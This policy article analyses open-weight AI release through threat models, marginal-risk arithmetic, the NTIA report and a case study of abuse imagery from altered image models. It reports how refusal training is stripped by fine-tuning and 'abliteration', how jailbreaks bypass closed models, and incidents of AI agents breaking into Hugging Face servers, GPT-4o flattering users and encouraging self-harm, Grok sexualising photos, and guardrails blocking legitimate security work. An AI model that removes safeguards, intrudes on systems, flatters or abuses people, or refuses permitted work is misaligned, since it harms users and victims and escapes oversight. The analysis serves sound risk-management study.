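# Open-weight AI models: deciding release policy from named harms, the pathways to them and the points where they can be stopped

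## What the release of weights changes, and what a threat model contains

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, are public, so anyone can download it, run it on their own hardware and alter it. A closed-weight model stays on its developer's servers, and other people use it through an app or a programming interface. Whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models is one of the main disputes in AI policy. Publishing them spreads a model's benefits widely, but it can't be reversed and it removes most of the developer's means of preventing misuse.

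One way to reason about decisions on releasing weights is to start with a particular harm and ask who would cause it, how the published weights would help them, and at what points someone could still stop them. This approach comes from computer security, where engineers draw up "threat models" of the systems they have to protect.

### Weights and degrees of openness

A current AI model consists of a large set of numbers, often billions, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that combines them with a user's input to produce an output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data well. After training, the weights hold nearly everything the model has learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by an international group of experts, leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.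 Copying the weights costs only the download and the disk space.

Some developers keep a model entirely to themselves. Others let the public use it through a single app, or let programmers send it requests through an interface (an API). Some APIs also allow fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples to change what it does. In all these cases the weights stay with the developer. With open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, anyone can download the weights.

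People often call such models "open source", which is usually inaccurate. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also publishes an Open Source AI Definition. Under it, users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the complete code for training and running the system, and must describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers tested the definition on existing models. OLMo and Pythia, both from non-profit research groups, met it, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. The distinction matters less for misuse than for research, because a malicious user needs only the weights and a program to run them.

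Downloading a model is easier than running it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight specialised processors, which would cost $200,000 or more upfront. A small version of DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer. A model's size therefore affects who can misuse it, although renting processors by the hour reduces the upfront cost.

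### What the developer gives up

Every request to a closed-weight model passes through servers that the developer or a business partner controls, so the developer can check who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. Anthropic banned accounts after it found uses of its Claude models that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes that discovery in part to the closed system. When people run a model on their own machines, the developer sees none of their requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that researchers also find it hard to learn how far the model has spread and what people do with it, and so where anyone could usefully intervene.

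Releasing the weights also means the developer can no longer enforce filters outside the model. Developers of closed-weight models commonly run separate programs that read incoming requests and outgoing answers and block what looks harmful. A developer can publish the same filters alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave them switched off.

Updates become voluntary. On a hosted service the developer repairs a fault once, for everybody. People who hold downloaded copies have to fetch the repaired version themselves, and some never will. The problem grows when many products rest on a few open models, because each product then inherits the same flaw. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe how such flaws can lead to correlated failures. (Their framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned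 with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.)

A developer cannot recall a model once its weights are released. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed-weight model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model of August 2025, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can delete a model from their pages, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. A determined person can still find a copy elsewhere.

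Finally, the developer can no longer control how the model is altered. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and downloaded weights retain that training, but it is fragile. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo it, and Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens it by accident. Other people edit the weights directly to remove refusals, a technique called "abliteration". CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated". An unskilled user can therefore download a model that someone else has already altered. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo the safeguards of any model, and that developers can at best make this harder. One of the more durable ways to do that is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns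 it.

Users bypass the refusals of closed-weight models with carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, and the fine-tuning that some developers sell as a service can also override safety training. But the developer of a hosted model may notice the abuse, and can then block the user and fix the fault. Once the weights are released, no one can do this for every copy.

### What release makes possible

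The same loss of central control produces the benefits of releasing weights. Some research into the inner workings of models requires access to the weights, and the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent safety researchers study a model close to the best of its time. A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own premises without sending confidential records to another company. Smaller firms can build products on a model they could not afford to train, which gives the large developers more competition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that open weights distribute power and reduce single points of failure.

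Open weights also help defenders, sometimes because closed models block legitimate security work. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. When the company tried to investigate with advanced closed-weight models, their guardrails misclassified its analysis as an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

### Five questions

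A threat model is a description of who would cause which harm, by what steps and against which defences. Computer security teams write one to decide which defences to work on. A stronger lock on the server room is of little use if the likely intruder is a former employee whose password still works. A threat model for a release of weights has to cover five questions.

1. Which harm is at issue, and to whom?
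2. Which actor would cause it, with what skill, money and aim?
3. Which steps lead from the published weights to the harm?
4. What does openness add to what the actor could do anyway?
5. Where along the way can someone prevent, slow, detect or repair the harm?

The other answers in a threat model depend on who the actor is. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools; skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine; professional teams; and well-resourced actors, whose means are comparable to those of the model's developer. They stress that these groups interact, since a professional team can remove the safeguards and republish the model for ordinary users. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes doing this kind of profiling before a developer publishes weights, while the results can still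 affect the decision.

The steps that lead to a harm, taken in order, form a pathway. Its bottleneck is the step at which most attempts fail, and a model that helps with every step except the bottleneck may hardly change the outcome. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds compared with a baseline in which the developer kept the weights private.

### From development to impact

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the route to harm into five stages, with a chance to intervene before each: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. The paper's running example is a criminal who uses a language model to write deceptive emails, each tailored to one employee of an arms manufacturer.

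| Stage | In the example | Intervention before this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer trains a capable language model | Leave out dangerous capabilities, or train the model to refuse more reliably |
| Diffusion (spread) | The model becomes available to the criminal | Release in stages, or offer access only through an API |
| Use | The criminal automates the writing of the emails | Avoidance: make staff names and addresses harder to find; threaten punishment |
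| Initial harm | An employee is deceived and the criminal gets into the company's files | Defence: train staff, flag suspicious emails, restrict access to sensitive files |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses | Remedy: keep false documents among the real ones, so that the stolen files mislead |

Bernardi and colleagues describe measures against a capability's development and diffusion as capability-modifying. Avoidance, defence and remedy are forms of adaptation, which take the spread of the capability as given and reduce the resulting damage. Releasing a model's weights ends the opportunity to intervene at the diffusion stage for that model. The developer can still apply capability-modifying measures to its next model, but society has to rely mostly on adaptation to limit harm from the released one.

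Bernardi and colleagues do not conclude that developers should keep their weights private. They argue that capability-modifying measures will become less effective anyway, because training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. The computing to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more organisations become able to train such models, some will publish them without safeguards. Society would then need to adapt better whatever the leading developers did, and better adaptation would also let it enjoy more of the benefits of openness at less risk.

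The framework has acknowledged limits. It helps people think of interventions, but it does not estimate how likely a harm is or whether a given intervention would work. The boundaries between stages are also partly a matter of choice. One analyst might treat the theft of the files as the initial harm, while another might treat their sale as the initial harm. A measure that the first analyst calls remedy could then count as defence for the second.

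### A worked example: the cloned voice

Suppose a fraudster downloads a voice-cloning model, uses it to imitate a young woman's voice, and calls her father to say she has had an accident and needs money at once.

The harm is the father's loss of savings. The FBI calls this a distress scam, and SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* puts reported losses from such scams at more than $5 million that year. That is less than 1 per cent of the $893 million, which covers every kind of AI-related scam. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives the total number of complaints as 22,364, in the bureau's first such count. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports losses above $30 million from schemes that used AI-written emails and voice cloning to defraud companies. Those schemes have different victims and call for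 different defences, so they need a separate threat model. All these figures may be too low, as the FBI cautioned, because a victim who never suspects a cloned voice will not report one.

We assume the actor is one person with little money and no technical skill beyond following installation instructions. He could not retrain a model, but he could use a copy that someone else had altered. If the voice model is small enough to run on a home computer, the cost of hardware will not stop him.

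A fraudster who clones a daughter's voice to get money from her father has to find a family and work out who is related to whom, obtain a recording of the daughter, generate the speech, keep the father too frightened to check the story, and collect the money without being traced by the police. The model only generates the speech. Fraudsters played the same trick on grandparents long before voice cloning, relying on tears and a bad telephone line instead of a good imitation. The bottleneck may well be persuading the father or collecting the money, and a better voice helps only with the persuasion.

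How much open weights add to the risk of voice-cloning fraud depends on what else the fraudster could use. A company that offers voice cloning as a hosted service can ask for proof that the speaker has consented, keep records for the police, close the fraudster's account and put an inaudible watermark in the audio. A fraudster who downloads a model faces no such checks, and Tse and colleagues note that users can remove any labelling the developer has built into the weights. This difference matters if hosted services do turn fraudsters away. If they accept any recording from anyone who ticks a box, the downloaded model offers little beyond somewhat more privacy. Total fraud losses don't show how much open weights contribute, because the same loss results whichever tool produced the voice.

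Most of the places to intervene lie outside the developer's reach. Prosecution may deter some fraudsters (avoidance). The father can hang up and ring his daughter on her usual number, and his bank can delay an unusual transfer (defence). If the money has already gone, the bank may be able to freeze it or refund him (remedy). These measures work equally well against a voice from a closed service. How well they work in practice is less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists media literacy, detection tools and legal liability among the responses to synthetic media, but finds little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI-related harms.

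For this harm, the case for withholding another voice model is weak as long as comparable models are public. It would be stronger for a model that could do something new, such as hold a convincing live conversation in a voice cloned from a few seconds of audio.

General claims about openness do not settle whether a developer should publish a particular model now, later or only to selected users, or whether the next pound spent on prevention should go to the developer or to the banks. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, wrote in a July 2026 letter that open models "broaden defensive capability" and make it easier to find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, doubted that open weights make safeguards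 easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. Even if Cappos is right about safeguards, releasing a voice model might add almost nothing to fraud. The companies could also be right about cyber defence, but that would not protect the target of a phone scam.

Weights cannot be recalled, and a threat model covers only the harms that somebody has thought of, so a developer has reason to leave a safety margin for other harms. But that reason applies equally to every release, so a developer cannot use it to decide which models to hold back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which rejects a simple choice between open and closed, calls for release decisions based on concrete, testable safety criteria. In the voice-cloning case, one such test would be to send the fraudster's request to existing hosted services and count how many refuse it.

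## The six-step test of marginal risk and its use by the US government

Counting how many hosted services refuse a fraudster's request shows what he could do if nobody had released the voice model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) builds a general test around that kind of comparison. Foundation models are large models that other people adapt to many uses. The paper's 25 authors work mainly at universities and non-profit groups, with a few at companies such as Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models. In July 2024, five months after the paper appeared, a US government agency based its advice to the president on the same idea.

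### The six steps

The test is a form of threat modelling. Anyone who claims that open models make some kind of misuse worse should do six things:

1. **Identify the threat.** Name the misuse, explain how someone would carry it out, and describe the likely actors and their resources.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** These may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as laws against distributing abuse material.
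4. **Give evidence of marginal risk.** Show what open models add, given the risk and the defences that already exist.
5. **Judge how easily defenders could respond.** They may strengthen old defences or build new ones, sometimes with the help of open models.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Say, for example, how fast models are expected to improve.

The evidence in step 4 means little without steps 2 and 3. A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk. A phishing email written by a model still has to get past the filters in email services and operating systems, which catch such messages whoever wrote them.

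Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to the automated search for software vulnerabilities, the flaws through which attackers break into computers. These attackers range from lone hackers to states. Much of the risk already existed, because defenders have to deal with every flaw when an attacker needs only one, and capable attackers have long used tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks. Defenders run the same tools on their own code, pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose the whole system.

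On marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this, but it was unclear whether the tools relied on open models. Closed models offered much the same help. ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 both found a recently discovered flaw in a piece of code they were given. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, but an attacker's request to find flaws in code may look just like one from the programmer who wrote it.

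Defence also seemed manageable. Researchers had used language models to extend a popular fuzzing tool, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improved models would not sharply favour attackers. Because they stated these assumptions, later readers can tell what would overturn the judgement. When they applied the same test to sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found considerable marginal risk.

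### What seven earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to review earlier research, choosing one study for each of seven kinds of misuse. Only the study of child sexual abuse material covered every step.

| Misuse studied | Steps missing | Steps covered in part |
|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing (scam emails tailored to the victim) | Existing defences, marginal risk, assumptions | Existing risk, ease of defence |
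| Cyberattacks with malware | Existing risk, marginal risk, assumptions | Threat, existing defences, ease of defence |
| Disinformation | Existing defences, marginal risk | Existing risk, ease of defence |
| Pandemic agents | Existing risk, marginal risk, ease of defence, assumptions | Existing defences |
| Voice-cloning scams | None | Existing risk, existing defences, marginal risk, ease of defence |
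| Sexual images made without consent | Existing defences, assumptions | Existing risk, marginal risk, ease of defence |
| Child sexual abuse material | None | None |

Four of the studies offered no evidence of marginal risk. The one on disinformation showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. But a propagandist also has to maintain fake accounts and evade platform moderators, which Kapoor and colleagues thought probably costs more than the writing.

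The 2023 Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of pandemic agents had the most gaps. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues asked whether releasing the weights of future language models would give many people access to pathogens that could cause a pandemic. They clearly described the threat of someone without training obtaining and creating such a pathogen. Kapoor and colleagues accepted that open models can give accurate information about these pathogens, but criticised the study for having no baseline. It did not compare the model's answers with what the same person could find on the internet, or examine whether that person could get them from a closed model by jailbreaking or fine-tuning it. It mentioned people's immunity to past viruses as an existing defence, but left out controls on the purchase of raw materials and of machines that make DNA.

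The MIT study had no baseline, so it could not show how much released weights would add. They might still add something, and Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed. The MIT group was also asking about future models, and a comparison with the internet in 2023 would have answered that question only for the models of 2023. Two studies from early 2024 did make the comparison and, according to Kapoor and colleagues, found no significant gain in access to information over the internet alone, but their results are also limited to the models of their time.

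### The arithmetic of marginal risk

Marginal risk, the risk with the release minus the risk without it, depends on the pathway, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attacker has to plan an attack, obtain the materials and carry it out. Half of those who try can make a workable plan, a tenth of those obtain the materials, and a fifth of that group carry out the attack. The chance of completing all three steps is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1 per cent.

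| What changes (all numbers invented) | Calculation | Chance of success | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: no release | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 1% | – |
| The model raises planning to 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 1.8% | 0.8 percentage points |
| The model doubles success at obtaining materials | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 2% | 1 percentage point |
| The same doubling, but a new defence halves success at carrying out the attack | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 1% | 0 |

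A model that makes nearly everyone a competent planner adds less risk than one that enables one person in five to obtain materials. Half of the attackers could already plan, so better planning can at most double the total risk. Obtaining materials is the bottleneck because only one attacker in ten could already do it, and a model that removed it altogether would multiply the total risk by ten.

The last row shows why the test includes the ease of defence, but the marginal risk there is zero only if the release prompts the new defence. If the authorities would have introduced it anyway, the baseline also falls, to 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5 per cent, and the release still adds half a percentage point.

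These rates describe one attacker. If a hundred people each have a 1 per cent chance of success, one succeeds on average. If easy access to a model draws in another hundred with the same chance, the expected number of successful attacks doubles, even though nobody has become more capable. A full estimate therefore also needs the number of people who try and the damage each success does.

### Choosing the baseline

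The answer also depends on what the release is compared with. A policy brief from the same research group, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), offers two points of comparison: closed models and pre-existing technologies. Kapoor and colleagues also allow hypothetical comparisons, such as releasing the same model through an API, but warn analysts not to assume that the API's safeguards would hold.

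Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker succeeds 1.8 per cent of the time with the new open model, 1 per cent with only a search engine, 1.5 per cent with a jailbroken closed model and 1.7 per cent with the open models already in circulation. The marginal risk of the new model is then 0.8, 0.3 or 0.1 percentage points, depending on the baseline, so two people who quote different figures may still agree on all the facts. A government that wants to know how far AI has changed the danger needs the comparison with the search engine. A developer choosing between an API and publication needs the comparison with the closed model. To find out whether withholding this one model would achieve anything, the developer has to compare it with the existing open models.

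### The NTIA report and its proposal to monitor

In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department, in Executive Order 14110, for advice on powerful models with widely available weights. The department gave the task to its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which received 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in 2024.

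NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met all of these conditions:

- it is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are closed;
- it is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models;
- it goes beyond the risk from weights that developers have already released.

In the invented example, only the last 0.1 percentage points would count. NTIA included the comparison with earlier releases because restrictions work best on models whose weights are not yet public, and it considered this comparison most relevant to policies that restrict weights. It also warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another.

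Few risks could pass such a strict test on the evidence available in 2024. In *Public Safety*, its report's chapter on weapons and cyberattacks, NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what the internet offered. It called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear. Part of the difficulty was that researchers mostly test models that are already public, so the evidence for restricting a model may arrive only after its release. The order's definition also excluded models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, including many of the image generators that people use to make sexual abuse material.

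NTIA concluded that the evidence at the time neither justified restrictions nor ruled out a future need for them. It recommended that the government monitor the risks. For each risk, officials would choose indicators to track, set a threshold for each indicator, and prepare responses in case it was crossed.

A sample grid for weapons showed how this might work, using two indicators: how much training a person needs to build the weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. If the model helped only people with a specialised doctorate, and suppliers already had to track purchases, the government would do nothing. If it helped someone with a master's degree, and the materials came from a specialist supplier under no legal restrictions, officials would consider restricting either the weights or the materials. If it helped an average person make a weapon from heavily regulated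 materials, the only option left was to restrict models. NTIA offered these entries as illustrations, but they make the decision on weights depend on the state of other defences.

NTIA also wanted the government to measure the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between a new capability appearing in leading closed models and reaching open ones. Officials would see the capability first in closed models and have that long to act. The agency admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

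President Trump revoked the order behind the report on 20 January 2025, according to notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile, but some of the measuring continued. In 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the leading US models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* adds that CAISI saw the gap widening, while an independent index showed it holding steady. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also jointly tested the cyber skills of another Chinese open-weight model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

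Other estimates of the runway are shorter. AISI put it at four to seven months for cyber skills, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a figure near the top of that range. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026. NTIA's report came out nine months after the order that commissioned it, so a government that began studying a capability when it first appeared might well finish too late.

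Measuring the lag was also the easier part of the proposal. Officials can learn from a lag in months how capable open models are, but not who could do harm with that capability or which defences would stop them. They would still have to decide in advance what to do at a given level of risk.

### A baseline that rises with every release

A developer who measures marginal risk against the current state of the world includes the risk from all earlier releases in the baseline. Suppose a regulator permits any release that raises a particular risk by no more than 2 per cent, and twenty developers in turn each raise it by the full 2 per cent. Every release passes, but together they raise the risk by about 49 per cent (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49), and nobody has assessed that total increase.

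Defenders of the test can reply that the comparison is still right for the twentieth developer. Withholding the twentieth model would leave the other nineteen in circulation and prevent only the last small increase in risk. The baseline also doesn't have to rise, since defences may improve between releases.

That answers the question of what one developer can achieve, but someone still has to track the total risk. A government could measure the risk before the first of the twenty releases and set a limit on the cumulative rise from that date. However, a fixed limit may block the last developer's release even if it adds no more risk than the first did. It also requires a record covering all developers, which no single company can keep. Tracking the total is most necessary where companies set their release limits relative to one another's models, as some now do.

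### Threats that nobody has listed

Kapoor and colleagues concede that their test covers only known risks and leaves out "unknown unknowns". NTIA recalled that early promoters of the World Wide Web expected it to bring people together and did not foresee that it could also make them lonely. Such an oversight is more serious if a developer has released a model's weights than if it has waited, because release is permanent. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can still open a closed model later.

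Delay therefore has a value that the six steps leave out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that waiting six months sacrifices benefits worth 6 units, and that there is a 2 per cent chance that the wait reveals a misuse that would have done 500 units of damage. Waiting then prevents 10 units of damage on average, which is more than the benefits lost. If the chance is only 1 per cent, waiting prevents 5 units on average and is not worthwhile. The calculation is weak because nobody knows how likely an unlisted threat is, and a sufficiently pessimistic guess would justify waiting for ever.

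Experience with delayed release is also inconclusive. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, smallest first, between February and November 2019, partly because it feared large-scale disinformation. It found no evidence of misuse in that time. The delay may have been unnecessary, or the smaller versions may have been of little use to propagandists.

Closed models offer some of the early warning that delaying a release is meant to provide. If they usually reach a capability months before open models, many forms of misuse should appear on hosted services first. This warning does not cover misuse that depends on altering the weights. For example, people who made sexual images fine-tuned open models on pictures of particular people, which monitoring hosted services could easily have missed.

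Tse and colleagues propose that developers of open-weight models set the capability levels that trigger action more conservatively than developers of closed models do. The margin can vary between releases. If a new model resembles ones the public has used for a year, people have had time to discover its unexpected uses. The case for a wide margin, or for a period of hosted access first, is much stronger when a model is well ahead of anything already released, because the public has had no chance to discover its unexpected uses.

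### Who has to prove what

The six steps set out what an analysis should contain but not how much marginal risk is too much, and *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) notes that the framework sets no exact criteria for assessment. Kapoor and colleagues regard the six incomplete studies as "insufficient evidence to demonstrate increased marginal societal risk". When the evidence is incomplete, the outcome depends on who had to supply it. If release is the default, developers may publish until a critic has completed all six steps, but the same gaps would keep the weights private if the developer had to show that the marginal risk is small. NTIA found the evidence inconclusive in both directions, which in practice meant no restriction.

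There are reasons to put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. NTIA expected restrictions to slow research, including safety research, and to push investment and talent towards more permissive countries. Some commenters on its inquiry argued that the US constitution protects the publication of weights as speech. But the benefits of openness need evidence too. Kapoor and colleagues describe the economic benefits as largely undocumented, and say that their test is not a complete guide to release decisions because it does not weigh benefits against risks.

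The burden of proof could instead depend on the harm and on who can gather the evidence. Before release, only the developer has the weights, so outsiders cannot run the comparison unless the developer lets them. This matters little for phishing, because critics can study the model after its release and email companies can adjust their filters if it causes trouble. Such later fixes could not undo a pandemic, so it is reasonable to ask a developer whose model might help someone cause one to make the comparison, or let others make it, before publishing the weights.

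## Sexual abuse imagery made with open image models

Abusers have altered open image models and traded the results for several years, so a threat model for sexual abuse imagery can draw on what people have done. By contrast, a pandemic started with a model's help is still hypothetical. Governments, hosting sites and payment firms have tried to stop abusers at several points, with mixed results.

### Harms and offenders

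This section covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which may be wholly synthetic or show a real child. It also covers intimate imagery of adults made without their consent, often with "nudification" tools that produce fake nude pictures of real people.

Synthetic CSAM can harm real children. It often features children the offender knows or victims of earlier abuse, and offenders use it to groom and blackmail children, according to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The extra volume may also make it harder for police to identify children who need rescuing. Report Remove is a British service that blocks intimate images of children from appearing online. Children have sent it 420 reports in 2026 of images they believed were faked or manipulated, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images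 Surge 40%* (2026).

The offenders differ in skill. Some adapt ordinary image models to produce abuse material and sell the altered versions, making significant profits according to the factsheet. Their customers need far less skill. A third group, people who know the victim, such as classmates or former partners, may never handle a model because an app does everything for them.

### The route from training data to injury

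| Step | What open weights change | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Developers collect training images | Little, since closed developers also use images from the web | Dataset builders, developers |
| A developer publishes the weights | Anyone can keep a copy | The developer |
| Offenders alter the model | They can do so privately | Police, under laws against the tools |
| Offenders share or sell altered versions | The files can be copied and traded | Hosting sites, payment firms, police |
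| Users create images | No filter or record stands in the way | Police |
| Users distribute the images | Nothing | Platforms, hotlines |
| Victims suffer injury | Nothing | Platforms, support services, courts |

Openness matters most in the middle of this pathway, between the release of the weights and the creation of an image. The pathway has no physical stage where most attempts would fail, such as obtaining materials or working in a laboratory. For an unskilled offender, the hardest step is probably finding a version that someone else has already altered, so the places that host such versions matter a great deal.

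### What the counts measure

The most widely quoted figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that finds abuse material online and works to remove it. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14 per cent more than the year before. The government's factsheet adds that 3,443 of these were videos, an increase of 26,385 per cent, which implies only 13 videos in 2024. If the IWF counted both years in the same way, still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600, and video accounted for the whole increase in the total.

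The number of still images then rose again. Analysts assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than in all of 2025, Free Press Journal reported, citing the Guardian. That six-month figure is close to the implied total for all of 2024.

These totals depend heavily on where analysts look. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found more than 2,500 realistic criminal images among one month's posts on a single dark-web forum, so one discovery can shift a yearly figure. The IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports instead of images, and gives 491 containing realistic AI material in 2025, up from 193. The foundation confirmed 311,610 reports of all kinds that year, so fewer than two in every thousand contained realistic AI material.

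The true share is probably higher. Images that stay on an offender's computer never reach the IWF, and investigators find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic images from photographs (Desmarais, 2026, *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds*). The AI material is also more extreme than the rest. According to the factsheet, 65 per cent of the AI videos fell into the most severe legal category.

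None of these counts identifies the model behind an image.

### Which models abusers use

Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight diffusion models, the usual type of image generator, have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They cite 2024 work by the Internet Watch Foundation and *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study by Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford.

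The Oxford researchers examined the public records of altered models on Hugging Face and on Civitai, an American site for sharing image models. They found almost 35,000 models built to depict particular real people, 96 per cent of them women. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. Most were on Civitai, and they derived from two families of open-weight models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. Some of the people were celebrities, while others had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

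Download counts do not measure how many abusive images people made. One person may download many versions, and some people wanted them for parody or fan art, although many of the descriptions signalled a sexual purpose. The study covered models of identifiable people in general and did not measure CSAM. The closest evidence on children is a page the IWF found, which linked to altered models of 128 named victims of sexual abuse. Each victim had a separate model that could produce new images of them, and anyone who kept a copy could go on using it.

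### Closed services have failed too

Hosted image generators have also produced sexual images of real people. In January 2024 the news site 404 Media traced fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift to a group that used Microsoft's Designer, a closed service. A much larger failure followed two years later, when users of X got its chatbot Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that the chatbot had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

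That estimate is not comparable with the IWF's counts because it includes pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, many of which would not meet the legal definition of abuse material. It still shows that a closed model can cause this harm on a large scale if its operator permits it, especially when the generator is built into a social network where the results appear immediately.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X within weeks, and xAI, the company behind Grok, restricted the feature for all users. No one can restrict the 35,000 altered models in the same way, because they are on private machines.

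The marginal risk of open weights therefore varies within this category. A careless hosted service may be nearly as useful as a downloaded model to an abuser who wants a crude fake nude of an adult. But most large hosted services would refuse to make severe material showing a particular child and could report the user, so a model that runs privately adds much more risk in that case.

### Cleaning the training data

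LAION-5B, a dataset released in 2022 by the German non-profit LAION, listed the web addresses and captions of more than 5 billion images. Developers used parts of it to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to abuse images.

Thiel could not lawfully browse for such material, so he selected entries that LAION's own software had rated as probably unsafe and compared them with databases of hashes (digital fingerprints) of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the matches. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside bodies had confirmed about 1,000 of them. The true number was probably higher, because the databases hold only known images and many of the links no longer worked.

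LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed. This kept the images out of training runs that used the new version and stopped LAION from directing people to them. It did not change the models that developers had already trained, and it may not have had much effect on what new models can do. The suspected entries made up fewer than one in a million of the dataset's entries, and Thiel thought they probably influenced the models' output but were not necessary for a model to produce abuse images.

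Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that passed a filter as harmless, which is the general form of this problem. Most of the research they review concerns text, where filtering worked best when developers removed whole fields of science or engineering, and less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Results for biology may not carry over to images.

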